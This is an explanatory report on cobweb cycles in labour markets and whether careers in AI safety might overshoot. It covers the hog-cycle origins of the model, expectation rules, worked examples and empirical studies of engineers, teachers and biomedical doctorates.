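# Cobweb cycles in the labour market as a model of AI safety careers

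## What is a cobweb cycle, and why might careers follow one?

A cobweb model is an economic model of a market in which suppliers decide how much to produce based on today's price but deliver it later, so price and quantity swing around their equilibrium. Economists developed it for farm goods and later applied it to occupations with long training, especially engineering. It might also apply to AI safety, the technical and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Advisers are urging people to enter that field now, and some of them will need years to qualify, but whether the model fits is an open question.

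A student deciding in 2026 whether to start a doctorate might read *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, and learn that the area has "a strong need for skilled researchers and engineers". The student enrols, trains for five years and looks for a post in about 2031, alongside everyone else who followed the same advice. The advice may have been accurate in 2026, but readers could not learn from it how many others would follow it. If posts have grown more slowly than graduates, the result is overshoot, meaning that more people finish training than there are posts for them, because they chose the field using information that was out of date by the time they graduated. Students choosing in 2031 then see a crowded field and go elsewhere, and by about 2036 employers may be short of people again.

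### The hog cycle

Economists first noticed the pattern in pig markets. In 1925 Mordecai Ezekiel, an American agricultural economist, described regular swings in the US hog market, and in 1927 the German scholar Arthur Hanau found them in Europe. When pork prices were high, farmers bred more pigs. Those pigs came to market together and the price fell, so farmers cut their herds, and the price eventually rose again. Writers had noticed similar swings in grain long before. Poitras (2022), in *Cobweb Theory, Market Stability and Price Expectations*, finds the earliest mention in a 1704 treatise by Pierre de Boisguilbert, who offered no explanation.

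The cobweb model grew out of the American economist Henry Ludwell Moore's work on the potato market. Moore estimated both a supply curve and a demand curve from the same data, relating the crop to the previous year's price for supply and to the current price for demand. He assumed that the market would return to balance after a disturbance, but in 1930 the Italian economist Umberto Ricci calculated that Moore's estimates implied swings that kept widening. Ricci also found that slight changes to the supply curve could keep the swings constant or make them shrink. Henry Schultz in the United States and Jan Tinbergen in the Netherlands published their own versions the same year, apparently independently. Lendjel (2000), in *The statistical origin of the cobweb diagram*, credits Moore with the first intuitive statement of the idea and Ricci, Schultz and Tinbergen with the mathematics.

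Nicholas Kaldor named the cobweb theorem in 1934 after the look of its diagram. *The Cobweb Theorem* (Ezekiel, 1938) is the summary that later economists cite. It describes the possible outcomes, in which swings shrink, repeat or grow, and discusses the theorem's limits, including that not all commodity cycles are cobwebs. Ezekiel wrote it after years of depression, which influenced his argument that even a perfectly competitive market has no automatic mechanism that keeps resources fully in use.

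Ronald Coase and R. F. Fowler studied the British pig market in 1935 and found, as Poitras recounts, that breeders reacted to a change in profitability at once, without the delay that the theory needs. They also thought that shifts in demand and in foreign supply were probably extremely important. A cycle caused by such outside shifts is not a cobweb, even if a chart of its prices looks the same. However, an American study by Bean in 1929 had found that the previous season's price was the dominant influence on acreage and hog numbers, and that the price two years back often mattered too. The simple model also predicts that price and output move in opposite directions, but later work on farm prices tended not to find this. So there was decent support for the claim that farmers follow recent prices, but much less for the claim that this alone produces the cycle.

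### The zigzag and its three conditions

*Cobweb Model of the Engineering Labor Market*, an appendix from the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, gives the clearest explanation of the diagram for careers. The chart shows the number of engineers along the bottom and their wage up the side. Supply slopes upward because a higher wage attracts more people, and demand slopes downward because employers hire fewer engineers when each costs more. The market begins where the two lines cross.

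Then demand jumps, as it did when the US government founded NASA in 1958. New engineers need about four years of training, so at first only the wage can change. It goes straight up, and employers complain of shortages. A horizontal line right from the high wage to the supply line shows how many students it attracts. Four years later they all enter the job market, and a vertical line down to the demand line gives the wage at which employers will hire that many. That wage is well below the one that attracted them, so people start to talk of a glut and enrolment drops. The path then goes left to the supply line and, four years later, up to the demand line. As this repeats, the path winds round the new crossing point like a web.

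Invented numbers make the swing easier to see. Suppose that 1,000 engineers earn a wage of 100, and that the jump in demand lifts the wage for those 1,000 to 130. Suppose too that every extra point of wage draws in 10 more engineers, while every extra 100 engineers lowers the wage by 5. The new balance point is 1,200 engineers at a wage of 120. The market gets there by a roundabout route:

| Years after the jump | Engineers | Wage | Complaint |
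|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 130 | shortage |
| 4 | 1,300 | 115 | glut |
| 8 | 1,150 | 122.5 | mild shortage |
| 12 | 1,225 | 118.75 | mild glut |

In this example, each swing is half the size of the one before. With other slopes, the swings could stay the same size or grow, depending on how strongly entrants respond to the wage compared with employers. Shortages come eight years apart, which is twice the length of training.

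According to Ezekiel, a cobweb cycle can occur only in a market that meets three conditions. Production must take at least one full period to change. Producers must plan as if today's price will last and their own plans will not affect it. Finally, the available supply must set the price.

In a career, production time is the training lag, the time between deciding to enter a field and being ready to take a job in it. The supply of workers can still change during the lag, just as farmers could reduce a harvest by ploughing a planted crop back into the soil. Students can drop out or take their degree to another kind of employer, and employers can hire people who have already trained elsewhere. According to the National Academies' appendix, immigration has allowed the number of engineers to change within about a year since Congress expanded temporary visas for skilled workers in 1990, making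 the cycles faster and the wage changes smaller.

Choosing a subject because its graduates are finding work now is like planning on today's price. Economists call this naive expectations, which means assuming that the job market at the end of training will look as it does today. One student can reasonably assume that their own choice has no effect on the market, but the assumption fails when several thousand students make it at once. A more careful student would look at the pipeline, meaning everyone now in training who has not yet taken a job in the field, and lower their expectations accordingly. Career advice adds an information delay to the training lag, because an adviser has to notice a change in the job market, write about it and find readers, so a student choosing in 2026 may be responding to the market of 2025.

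The link from supply to price is the hardest of the three to carry over. For engineers the price is the wage. In occupations where pay hardly falls, extra applicants instead lower the chance of getting a post, and qualified applicants queue for a fixed number of posts. A lower chance of a job could put off the next cohort just as a lower wage would, so a cobweb is still possible. But a long queue is weak evidence of a cycle, because a shortage of permanent posts can produce a queue without a boom in enrolment. *A Discrete-Time Model of the Academic Pipeline in Mathematical Sciences* (2026) simulates American mathematics departments that can hire only when someone leaves, and postdoctoral researchers pile up even when the number of new doctorates stays level or falls. The paper does not test this mechanism against career data.

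### AI safety as a line of work

Much technical AI safety work concerns alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. The Korean newspaper 세계일보 (*성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…‘AI 안전’ 인력 찾는 기업들*) describes an OpenAI job that involves designing experiments to test whether a model follows human intentions, and developing ways for people to understand and oversee its judgements. One sample project in an Anthropic advert is to train a model to defeat safety techniques and then measure how well the existing defences hold. Other jobs involve little or no research of this kind. 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* also lists governance and policy, security, hardware, and "fieldbuilding", which means bringing new people into the field and supporting them.

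The employers are AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute, nonprofits, and university research groups. Many are small. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that measures what new AI models can do, had 35 staff in the summer of 2026, while AI companies and governments sought its help. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR could raise the money to grow many times over but lacked the people to do so, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026).

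The closest counterpart in AI safety to the founding of NASA is the present surge in demand for workers. According to LinkedIn figures reported by 세계일보, hiring demand for AI safety jobs rose 91% in a year. LinkedIn's category runs from technical research to building safeguards into products, so the figure does not show that research posts grew at a similar rate.

People enter AI safety by two main routes. The older one is a doctorate, usually in machine learning. The *AI safety researcher career review*, an earlier 80,000 Hours text, recommended it for research posts but not for engineers, who could take a master's degree or learn in industry. The newer route is a fellowship, a short funded placement with a mentor and a cohort. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists such programmes for people outside the usual academic and company channels. Most require neither a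 doctorate nor earlier publications, but according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many accept fewer than 3% of applicants. It also estimates that between 2,000 and 2,500 fellows should finish in 2026. Both figures come from one author, and the acceptance rates are based on research not yet published.

Fellowships complicate the comparison with engineers because they let physicists and software engineers retrain in a few months. Like the immigrant engineers in the National Academies' account, these people arrive quickly and shorten the cycle. Students who start a doctorate are more like the engineering students in the basic cobweb model, who take years to train. Both groups get the same advice, and those who retrained may already have filled the posts by the time the doctoral students are ready.

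### What would have to be true

No published study appears to fit a cobweb model to AI safety careers, so this report infers its application from other occupations. The closest work on the subject is *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated*, an essay that builds three simple models of the field's "career-advice economy". The models show how sincere advice can recommend gambles that mostly fail, and why nobody can tell, without better data, whether the failure rate is healthy or wasteful. The essay examines the odds for a person who changes career, while a cobweb model describes how those odds change over time as one cohort's choices alter the next cohort's prospects.

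For that claim to hold in AI safety, a sizeable share of entrants would have to take the slow route and choose it based on current reports of demand. If most new staff come through fellowships or move from neighbouring jobs, the lag is short and a surplus has little time to build up unnoticed. Entrants would also have to overlook the people already in training, or underestimate how many there are. That seems plausible in a field with no central register of trainees, but nobody has measured it.

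The most doubtful requirement is that a crowded market deters later entrants, because people do not enter AI safety only for the jobs. The professionals interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* spoke of concern about catastrophic risk and a sense of responsibility, and at least three had left stable, well-paid positions. Rodriguez makes a similar appeal in *It's still up to us in 2027*, a podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, calling on listeners to switch to AI safety because AI companies may soon hand over the development of new models to the models themselves. More applicants push down a high wage, but they do not weaken this reason for entering. If people enter because of the danger, a surplus could persist for years without the fall in enrolment that returns a cobweb market to shortage.

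The short history of AI safety also makes the model hard to test. If a doctorate takes five years, the simple model predicts a shortage about every ten years. AI safety began to grow quickly only around 2020, so even if it followed the model exactly, it would not yet have completed one cycle. Researchers could look sooner for half a cycle, in which a cohort enters on news of a shortage and finds a worse job market when it finishes, and applications then drop in a way that neither a funder's collapse nor a change in the law explains.

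## When does overshoot grow, and when does it die out?

Whether the swings die out, as they did in the engineering example, depends on how sharply pay falls when more people enter the field, how strongly students respond to pay, and how they forecast their future pay.

### Two slopes and one number

Suppose that pay falls by b for each extra worker, and that s more people enter for each extra unit of pay they expect. In the engineering example b was 0.05, because 100 extra engineers lowered the wage by 5, and s was 10. It helps to measure every wage as a gap from the balance point, so that a gap of 0 means the market is in balance. If students expect a wage that is e above the balance point, s × e too many of them enter, and each one lowers the wage by b. When they graduate, the gap in the actual wage is

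gap = −b × s × e = −r × e, where r = b × s.

Under naive expectations, the gap that students expect is the gap at the start of their training, so

new gap = −r × previous gap.

The minus sign makes shortages and gluts alternate, and r sets the size of each swing relative to the last. If r is below 1, the swings shrink and the market is stable. If r is exactly 1, they repeat forever, and if r is above 1, they grow. In the engineering example, r was 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so each swing was half the size of the one before.

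Now suppose that a lasting jump in demand leaves the wage 100 above its new balance point:

| Rounds of training since the jump | Wage gap if r = 0.8 | Wage gap if r = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | −80 | −125 |
| 2 | 64 | 156 |
| 3 | −51 | −195 |

On the chart, r is below 1 when the demand line is flatter than the supply line. Economists often put this in terms of elasticity, the percentage by which supply or demand changes when the price changes by 1%. As Poitras explains, swings grow when supply is more elastic than demand. In a labour market, that would happen if students readily changed subject for slightly better pay, while employers took on extra graduates only if wages fell a lot.

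A stable market can still take decades to settle. With r = 0.8, the gap needs ten rounds to shrink to about a tenth of its original size. For a four-year degree that is 40 years, roughly a working life, and other shocks would surely hit the market in that time.

Growing swings cannot continue forever, because the number of entrants cannot fall below zero. Poitras recounts another reason, which the economist Norman Buchanan gave in 1939: producers in a growing or repeating cycle would lose more than they earned and could not stay in business. His argument applies less well to careers. A farmer who misjudges the market several times goes bankrupt, but most students choose a first occupation once, and the next cohort has not yet suffered from the mistake.

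With straight supply and demand lines, the model produces a steady, repeating cycle only if r is exactly 1, which is very unlikely. If a real market keeps swinging by similar amounts, then either its supply or demand must be curved or new shocks must keep disturbing it, and the shape of a chart alone is not enough to tell which.

### Entrants who remember earlier wages

Students might give some weight to earlier wages too. Nerlove (1958), in *Adaptive Expectations and Cobweb Phenomena*, brought this idea into the cobweb model, using a rule that the economist Phillip Cagan had introduced in work on hyperinflation. Under adaptive expectations, people move their forecast part of the way towards the latest observation:

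new forecast = λ × latest wage + (1 − λ) × previous forecast.

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and λ = 1 gives naive expectations. If λ is 0.5, the latest wage counts for half of the forecast, the one before it for a quarter, the one before that for an eighth, and so on.

To see what this does to the swings, suppose that the previous forecast had a gap of e. It produced a wage with a gap of −r × e. Putting both into the rule gives

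new forecast gap = λ × (−r × e) + (1 − λ) × e = [1 − λ(1 + r)] × e.

Each round therefore multiplies the forecast gap by 1 − λ(1 + r). The wage gap is always −r times the forecast gap, so it changes by the same multiple. The market is stable when this multiplier lies between −1 and 1, which means that λ must be below 2/(1 + r). For r = 1.25 the limit is about 0.89. The same jump in demand now has very different results, depending on how much weight students give to the latest wage:

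| Weight on the latest wage (r = 1.25) | Multiplier | Wage gap over the first rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (naive) | −1.25 | 100, −125, 156, −195 |
| 0.9 | −1.025 | 100, −102.5, 105, −108 |
| 0.5 | −0.125 | 100, −12.5, 1.6, −0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.775 | 100, 77.5, 60, 47 |

Putting more weight on the latest wage can thus turn a stable market into an unstable one. Students who react fully to every change in pay do worse as a group than students who react by half, even though their information is equally fresh. Very light weight, however, makes the market slow to adjust. In the last row, the wage never swings below the balance point, but almost half the original shortage remains after three rounds because students are slow to believe that demand has risen.

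Adaptive expectations make the range of stable markets much wider. With a weight of 0.5, the market stays stable until r reaches 3. But they do not rule out instability, as Nerlove found when he estimated the slopes for three American crops from 1909 to 1932. Poitras reports that cotton and corn appeared stable, while wheat appeared unstable whichever way Nerlove measured the response of supply. Nerlove found the wheat result hard to believe. He suggested that it might hold only within the range of prices in his data, and that buyers might respond much more strongly at lower prices.

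Students could also project a trend forward, expecting a wage that has just risen to rise again. Arnold Collery added this kind of forecast to the cobweb model in 1955, using a rule that adds a fraction of the latest change to the latest price. If the fraction is one half, the market is stable only when r is below 0.5, compared with 1 under naive expectations. A market with r = 0.8, which would settle under naive expectations, now goes 100, −170, 244. The fraction can also be negative, when people expect part of the latest change to reverse, and a moderate negative value makes the market more stable. People enthusiastic about a growing field probably behave more like the positive case, though that is a guess about psychology.

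### Entrants who forecast the market

Under all these rules, students keep making predictable errors. With naive expectations and r = 0.8, students who expect a gap of 100 get −80, and students who expect −80 get 64, so their forecasts have the wrong sign every time. Edwin Mills objected in 1961 that otherwise rational people would not keep using a forecast that experience so obviously contradicts.

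Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, proposed that people's expectations match, on average, the predictions of the relevant economic theory. He wanted to explain survey evidence that the average forecast in an industry is more accurate than naive models and as accurate as elaborate systems of equations. The hypothesis requires only that producers' errors follow no pattern they could have spotted. Producers can still disagree with one another, be wrong or never do the mathematics.

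In the cobweb model this removes the cycle. Students know that an expected gap of e would bring in enough people to produce an actual gap of −r × e. Their forecast can be right on average only if e equals −r × e, and since r is positive, e must be 0. Students therefore expect the balance wage, because any premium they could foresee would attract enough people to remove it. In the engineering example, they would see the wage jump to 130 and work out that it could not last. Four years later, 1,200 engineers would be working at a wage of 120, instead of 1,300 at 115, and the zigzag would stop.

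Surprises still move wages under rational expectations. A demand shock, meaning a change in the number of posts that entrants did not cause, might come a year before a large cohort graduates and leave many of them without work. But shortages and gluts no longer systematically lead to one another.

Muth also found a case in which adaptive expectations are rational. If every shock to supply is permanent, the best forecast is an average of past prices that gives less and less weight to older ones, the form Nerlove used. The right weight on the latest price depends on the slopes of supply and demand. In the notation used here it is 1/(1 + r), which is also the weight that makes the multiplier zero. The rule works equally well for a permanent jump in demand. For the engineers, r was 0.5, so the right weight is two thirds. Two thirds of the new wage of 130 plus one third of the old wage of 100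 is 120, the new balance point. Students using this rule would forecast the wage correctly without knowing how many others had enrolled.

Choosing the right weight is the hard part, because a student would need to know how strongly other students and employers respond to pay, and whether the latest change will last. If the change is temporary, a weight of two thirds is far too high.

Individual mistakes matter little in Muth's model unless they are strongly correlated, because one producer's optimism cancels another's pessimism. Mistakes in career choice may be strongly correlated, since students who read the same guide, follow the same news and talk to the same mentors are likely to make the same error. Muth also considered producers who get their news a period later than others, but he left open whether such imperfections are important in practice.

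He also argued that poor forecasts create an incentive to correct them. If a theory predicted prices better than producers did, someone could profit from it by storing goods, running a firm or selling forecasts, until the advantage disappeared. A student who foresees a glut has fewer options. They can choose another subject, or enrol during a slump when others stay away, but cannot bet on the profession's wages falling.

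Even so, a few such students can make a large difference. The appendix on engineers, which is part of the National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018), notes that the market reaches balance faster the more forward-looking students are. The linear model shows how many it takes. Suppose that a share m of entrants correctly foresee the wage at graduation and the rest are naive. Then

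new gap = −r × (1 − m)/(1 + r × m) × previous gap.

With r = 1.25, the swings shrink once m exceeds 10%, and with m at 20% each swing is 0.8 times the last. This calculation favours stability, because it assumes that the forward-looking students know how many others are naive and respond to pay as strongly as the naive students do. In *Local convergence properties of a cobweb model with rationally heterogeneous expectations*, Branch (2002) lets people choose between rational, naive and adaptive forecasts. He finds that the market can return to balance after a small disturbance if the adaptive forecast puts enough weight on past prices and costs nothing to use.

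### Workers stay for decades

So far we have assumed that each cohort makes up the whole supply. That is roughly right for pigs, which farmers sell once, but an engineer may work for 40 years. Each new cohort joins the people already working, and the total number of workers determines pay. Poitras lists this among the problems with applying Ezekiel's conditions in practice, because one period's production of a long-lived product only adds to the total supply.

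The stock of existing workers makes enrolment far more volatile than employment. Suppose a country has 1,000 engineers and 5% of them leave the profession each year. Universities need to produce 50 graduates a year to keep the number of engineers steady. If employers then want 1,100 engineers, a graduating class of 150, three times the usual size, would supply them in a single year. After that, the country would need only 55 graduates a year. Enrolment would boom and then collapse even though nobody had made a mistake.

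Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, developed a model of occupational choice that includes this stock. The National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment*, a chapter on the market for doctoral scientists and engineers, describes an earlier version with four equations:

- Demand: the wage depends on how many engineers there are and on anything that shifts demand, such as research spending.
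- Entry: the number of new students depends on the career earnings they expect, on how attractive other professions are and on how many students started the year before.
- Stock: the number of engineers this year is last year's number, minus those who left, plus the new graduates.
- Expected career prospects: students add up the pay they expect over their future careers, counting distant pay for less than pay soon after graduation.

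The four equations form a loop. Prospects determine entry, entry changes the stock of engineers some years later, the stock changes the wage, and students consider that later wage when they judge their prospects. Entry therefore falls when students expect many engineers at graduation, so a large number of students already enrolled discourages the next class from starting. This is the main difference from the simple cobweb. How well real students look ahead in this way is an empirical question.

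QuantEcon's *Rosen Schooling Model*, an online lecture that implements the Ryoo–Rosen model in code, shows how forward-looking students respond to a rise in demand for engineers. With four years of training, 5% of engineers leaving each year and pay that hardly falls as the number of engineers grows, entry rises and the stock of engineers builds up. If pay is 20 times as sensitive to the number of engineers, entry rises at first and then drops below its normal level, because the early entrants have pushed pay down. Lengthening the training from four years to seven or ten makes the rise in entry smaller.

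A boom may fade before the students graduate, which explains the last result even though long training is supposed to cause the trouble. If only a fifth of a pay premium survives each year, almost nothing is left after four years, and the lecture finds practically no extra entry. If 95% survives each year, students respond strongly. If 80% survived each year and students discounted future pay by about 5% a year, as they do in the lecture, a premium of 100 today would be worth about 76 to someone starting a one-year course but only 26 to someone starting a five-year doctorate. Naive students would count the full 100 in both cases, so the gap between a naive response to a boom and a forward-looking one grows with the length of training.

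In this kind of model, graduations can slump after a boom even when students forecast rationally. *Enrollment Responses to Labour Market Conditions* (Majumdar and Shimmotsu, 2006) estimated a model based on Ryoo and Rosen's for Canadian scientists and engineers, then simulated a rise in the share of the economy devoted to research and development. After a permanent rise, the market adjusted fairly smoothly, getting to within 80% of its final level in about two to eight years, on top of the four years of study. After a one-time rise, the number of graduates went up, then fell below its normal level and stayed there for a long period while the extra graduates worked their way through the market. The graduation figures alone might look like a cobweb, but the students in the simulation made no systematic error.

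Doctorates are harder to model than the four-year engineering degree because, according to the National Academies chapter, the lags are much longer and people with different levels of degree can replace one another. The chapter adds that the start of a decline in demand may matter most to prospective students, but such turning points show up in the data only years later. Research grants complicate the model further because they pay for doctoral students as project staff, so a rise in grant money can draw people into training without creating permanent posts for them afterwards. Students may also overestimate their own chances of success, in which case even accurate figures on typical pay would not stop too many from entering.

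Postdoctoral posts resemble storage for farm goods. Cobweb theorists found that traders who can store part of a harvest spread the effect of a good or bad year and steady the price. A pool of postdoctoral researchers can likewise supply trained people quickly when demand rises, until it runs out. But storing grain costs little compared with keeping a scientist in temporary work for several years.

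### One hundred vacancies

An example with no wages at all makes the effect of the training lag easier to follow. The numbers are invented and the arithmetic is this report's own. A new field has 100 vacancies, and employers never add any more. Each year the number of people who start training is 40% of the vacancies still open at the time, so students respond to the posts they can see and ignore the pipeline. Nobody drops out, and trained people fill posts as soon as they finish. With a five-year training lag, the steps are:

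| Year | People who have finished training | Vacancies still open | New entrants | Total entrants so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 0 | 100 | 40 | 80 |
| 3 | 0 | 100 | 40 | 120 |
| 4 | 0 | 100 | 40 | 160 |
| 5 | 0 | 100 | 40 | 200 |
| 6 | 40 | 60 | 24 | 224 |
| 7 | 80 | 20 | 8 | 232 |
| 8 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 232 |

By year 3 enough people are in training to fill all 100 posts, but every post is still vacant and students keep enrolling. Graduates first miss out in year 8, when 40 people compete for the last 20 posts. New students stop enrolling at once, but 112 people are still in training and finish over the next four years, bringing the total trained for the 100 posts to 232.

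With a two-year lag, two classes of 40 start before anyone finishes, followed by classes of 24 and 8, for a total of 112. With a one-year lag, the classes are 40, 24, about 14 and so on, shrinking as the posts fill, and the total approaches 100 without passing it. Beyond two years, each extra year of training adds another class of 40 to the surplus. A year's delay in news about vacancies would have the same effect.

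This differs from the simple cobweb, where the training lag affects the time between swings but not their size. The simple model treats everyone who enters during one lag as a single class that decides once. In the vacancy example, a new class decides each year, so when training is long, several classes commit before the first one reaches the job market.

Caution among students can offset a long lag. If yearly entry were 20% of open vacancies instead of 40%, five-year training would produce 140 people, and at 10% it would produce 101. But lower entry also fills posts more slowly. At 40% all the posts are full by year 8, while at 10% about 40 are still empty in year 11. If the work is urgent, some later surplus may be worth accepting to fill the posts sooner.

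Dropping out reduces overshoot less than one might expect, because vacancies stay open longer and attract more entrants. If a quarter of each class left before finishing, 186 people would still qualify.

The example produces one large overshoot and no cycle, because nobody ever leaves a post. Suppose instead that 5% of the people in posts leave each year, opening five posts. A queue of 132 people would take about 26 years to clear if nobody gave up. Someone in the queue would fill each opening at once, so students would see no vacancies in that time and none would start training. When the queue ran out, the next person to train would still be five years from finishing.

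## Do students follow today's job market or anticipate tomorrow's?

Economists have studied this question since the 1970s using data on engineers, lawyers, teachers and scientists. They still disagree, partly because students who follow today's market and students who anticipate tomorrow's usually make the same choice. If high pay lasts for ten years, a student who assumes that today's wage will continue enrols, and so does a student who carefully forecasts the wage at graduation. Their choices differ only when demand is about to change, or when so many people are already in training that high pay cannot last. Most data sets contain only a few such moments.

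### Physicists and engineers

Jobs for American physicists became scarce shortly before economists began this work. Gruner wrote in *Why There Is a Job Shortage* that everyone had believed the demand for scientists with doctorates was inexhaustible. Alpher, Fiske and Porter wrote in *Physics manpower* that a whole generation had grown used to "automatic careers", in which a physicist's greatest problem was choosing among the openings.

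The Harvard economist Richard Freeman examined how the number of physicists and their pay had adjusted since 1948 (*Supply and Salary Adjustments to the Changing Science Manpower Market*, 1975). He then fitted a cobweb model to American engineers for 1948 to 1972 (*A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers*, 1976). One equation explains how many first-year students choose engineering, using engineers' starting salaries, salaries in other professions and the previous year's engineering enrolment. Another explains starting salaries, using the size of the latest graduating class, national spending on research and development (R&D) and the output of durable goods such as machinery. In the model, a large graduating class lowers starting pay, which shrinks the next first-year class.

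For his master's thesis, *Engineering Undergraduate Enrollment and the Engineering Labor Market*, Syverson (1988) repeated Freeman's work and extended it to 1986. He describes how employers can make the swings worse. When demand rises, they set next year's salary from the new demand and last year's supply of graduates, so they raise pay too far and attract too many students. He also suggests that students react less to pay than to the openings that a large class has already filled, so the cobweb mechanism could work even where pay hardly changes.

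Freeman's first version of the model, for 1948 to 1967, accounted for about 90% of the variation in enrolment and pay. When Syverson replicated it, he got a much weaker fit for those years and few statistically significant effects, which he attributed partly to poor data from just after the war. For 1948 to 1972, his results matched Freeman's almost exactly. R&D spending alone accounted for 94% of the variation in starting salaries, although any two series that climb for decades tend to correlate closely.

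Syverson then fitted the model to the years up to 1984 and compared its output with actual enrolment. These are the main turning points, along with the last two years, which he had kept out of the fit:

| Year | First-year engineering students | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 (low) | 30,100 | 37,863 |
| 1957 (peak) | 78,757 | 79,566 |
| 1962 (low) | 64,707 | 65,664 |
| 1965 (peak) | 79,872 | 83,717 |
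| 1973 (low) | 51,925 | 59,251 |
| 1982 (peak) | 115,303 | 106,976 |
| 1985 | 103,225 | 103,059 |
| 1986 | 99,238 | 96,067 |

The model follows the long swings in enrolment but understates the largest ones. The only tests on new data are for 1985, when it missed by 166 students, and 1986, when it missed by about 3,200. Using the previous year's enrolment as the forecast would have missed by about 2,000 and 4,000, so the model did better in both years, but not by much in 1986.

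Population growth cannot explain the swings. The number of 18-year-old men rose throughout the 1960s and 1970s, while engineering enrolment fell by a third between 1965 and 1973 and then more than doubled. When Syverson added the total number of college freshmen to the model, it made almost no difference.

These results leave little doubt that engineering students respond to the job market. They do not show that students ignore the future, because Freeman's equations include no forecast of the job market. Even a student who looked ahead would avoid a field with a large graduating class, since most of those graduates would still be competing for jobs four years later.

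### Lawyers, teachers and engineers again

B. Peter Pashigian assumed the opposite in a 1977 study of American lawyers, which Syverson summarises. In his model, first-year law students do not consistently overestimate or underestimate their future earnings. Entry to law school depends on the number of practising lawyers, the number of students in the pipeline, and demand, which mainly followed the size of the economy. Pashigian found that the market moved towards balance very slowly and concluded that a cobweb does not describe it. In 1984 Aloysius Siow also modelled would-be lawyers as forward-looking.

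Pashigian's study is weak evidence that law students look ahead, because his model assumes they do. Syverson noticed that Pashigian and Freeman started from opposing theories but arrived at very similar equations. In both, entry rises with demand and falls when other professions pay more or the field already has many people in it.

Schoolteaching offers a sharper test because children already born will need teachers several years from now, so students can easily foresee part of the demand. Gary Zarkin's *Cobweb versus rational expectations models* compared the two theories using American public school teachers. A cobweb model fitted the data almost as well as a model with forward-looking students, even though demand had gone through large changes that people could have forecast. But the two models behaved very differently when he simulated them. A model can therefore match past enrolment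 closely and still be a bad guide to the effects of a new policy or a change in demand.

Zarkin (1985), in *Occupational Choice*, estimated a model in which students consider future demand as well as starting pay. Future demand strongly influenced decisions to qualify as a secondary school teacher but not as an elementary school teacher, although both groups had access to the same kind of information. So students may look ahead in one branch of a profession but not in another, and a result for engineers may not apply even to neighbouring fields.

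Ryoo and Rosen's work on engineers is the strongest reply to Freeman. In early results presented at a National Academies workshop, they compared four ways students might form expectations: from future wages, past wages, a mixture of the two, or current wages alone, which gives the cobweb. They concluded that engineering students look ahead, so enrolment should be less volatile than a simple cobweb suggests.

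Testing this is difficult because pay affects enrolment and enrolment later affects pay. According to Blume-Kohout and Clack's *Are Graduate Students Rational?* (2013), Ryoo and Rosen got around this by using military R&D spending from three and four years earlier. Such spending changes how many engineers employers want, and they argued that it affects students only through their job prospects. If so, any enrolment change that follows it is a response to the market. They estimated a large response, with a 1% rise in engineers' relative pay raising entry by 2.5% to 4.5%.

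In the 2004 paper, they concluded only that a model in which students use some forward-looking elements fits the data "reasonably well". They also doubted that young adults choosing a profession have enough experience to make the forecasts that the theory requires. The two statements are compatible, because a market can behave as if everyone looks ahead when only a minority do. As the previous section showed, when r = 1.25, the swings stop growing if 10% of entrants look ahead. Researchers cannot tell from national enrolment figures whether there are a few good forecasters or many mediocre ones.

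Ryoo and Rosen also concluded that governments should not subsidise training ahead of demand unless they know more about the future market than students and employers do. Freeman's model would support more intervention, since naive students would benefit from being told how many others had enrolled.

Studies have also found evidence of cobwebs in other occupations. Leffler and Lindsay reported in 1979 that people entering medicine had short-sighted expectations, and Borghans and colleagues concluded in 1996 that a cobweb model described the choices of Dutch technical students well. In 2004 Billiot and colleagues found a similar pattern among American accountants.

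Doctorates may be the hardest case for the forward-looking theory, because the lags are longer and turning points in demand show up only years later. The National Academies workshop report calls a model that could predict such turning points a better goal but "probably unachievable". A doctoral student could forecast the long-run trend sensibly and still graduate into a slump. In biology the wait is even longer, because more than 80% of new doctorates at the time went on to postdoctoral study before looking for a permanent job.

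### Biomedical doctorates after the NIH boom

Congress raised the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, from about $13.7 billion in 1998 to almost $28.1 billion in 2004. Laboratories hired more people, and biomedical scientists' pay rose relative to what biology and chemistry graduates earned in other work. Because a doctorate often takes six years or more, scientists trained abroad filled most of the new postdoctoral posts. Enrolment in American doctoral programmes rose, and the extra graduates entered the job market just as NIH funding stopped growing.

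Blume-Kohout and Clack used this episode to test the two theories. The cobweb theory predicts that enrolment follows pay in the year when students enter, while rational expectations predicts that it follows pay six years later, when they finish. The study used annual figures for 1999 to 2010 and measured enrolment as a share of new biology and chemistry graduates, so that a larger graduating class would not be mistaken for greater interest in doctoral study. It used drug companies' earlier R&D spending as the outside influence on demand, rather than government research money as Ryoo and Rosen had, because NIH grants also pay for doctoral students.

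| Pay that enrolment might follow | Change in enrolment for a 1% rise in relative pay | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Year of entry | +3.4% | 1.6 |
| Year of entry, allowing for NIH-funded student places | +3.9% | 1.8 |
| Six years after entry | −0.3% | 0.3 |
| Six years after entry, allowing for NIH-funded student places | −0.5% | 1.3 |

Students appeared to respond strongly to current pay but not at all to the pay they would find when they entered the job market. The response to current pay is close to what Ryoo and Rosen found for engineers.

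The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Each estimate uses only eight years of data. In the simplest version, the effect of last year's enrolment on this year's is about 1.55. Any number above 1 implies that enrolment would grow without limit even if pay never changed, which doesn't happen in any real programme, so the estimate probably counts some growth from the NIH boom as momentum. The test of foresight also compares students' choices with what happened later, including the recession that began in 2007, which few of them could have predicted. With only eight observations, one large surprise could hide the fact that students were trying to look ahead.

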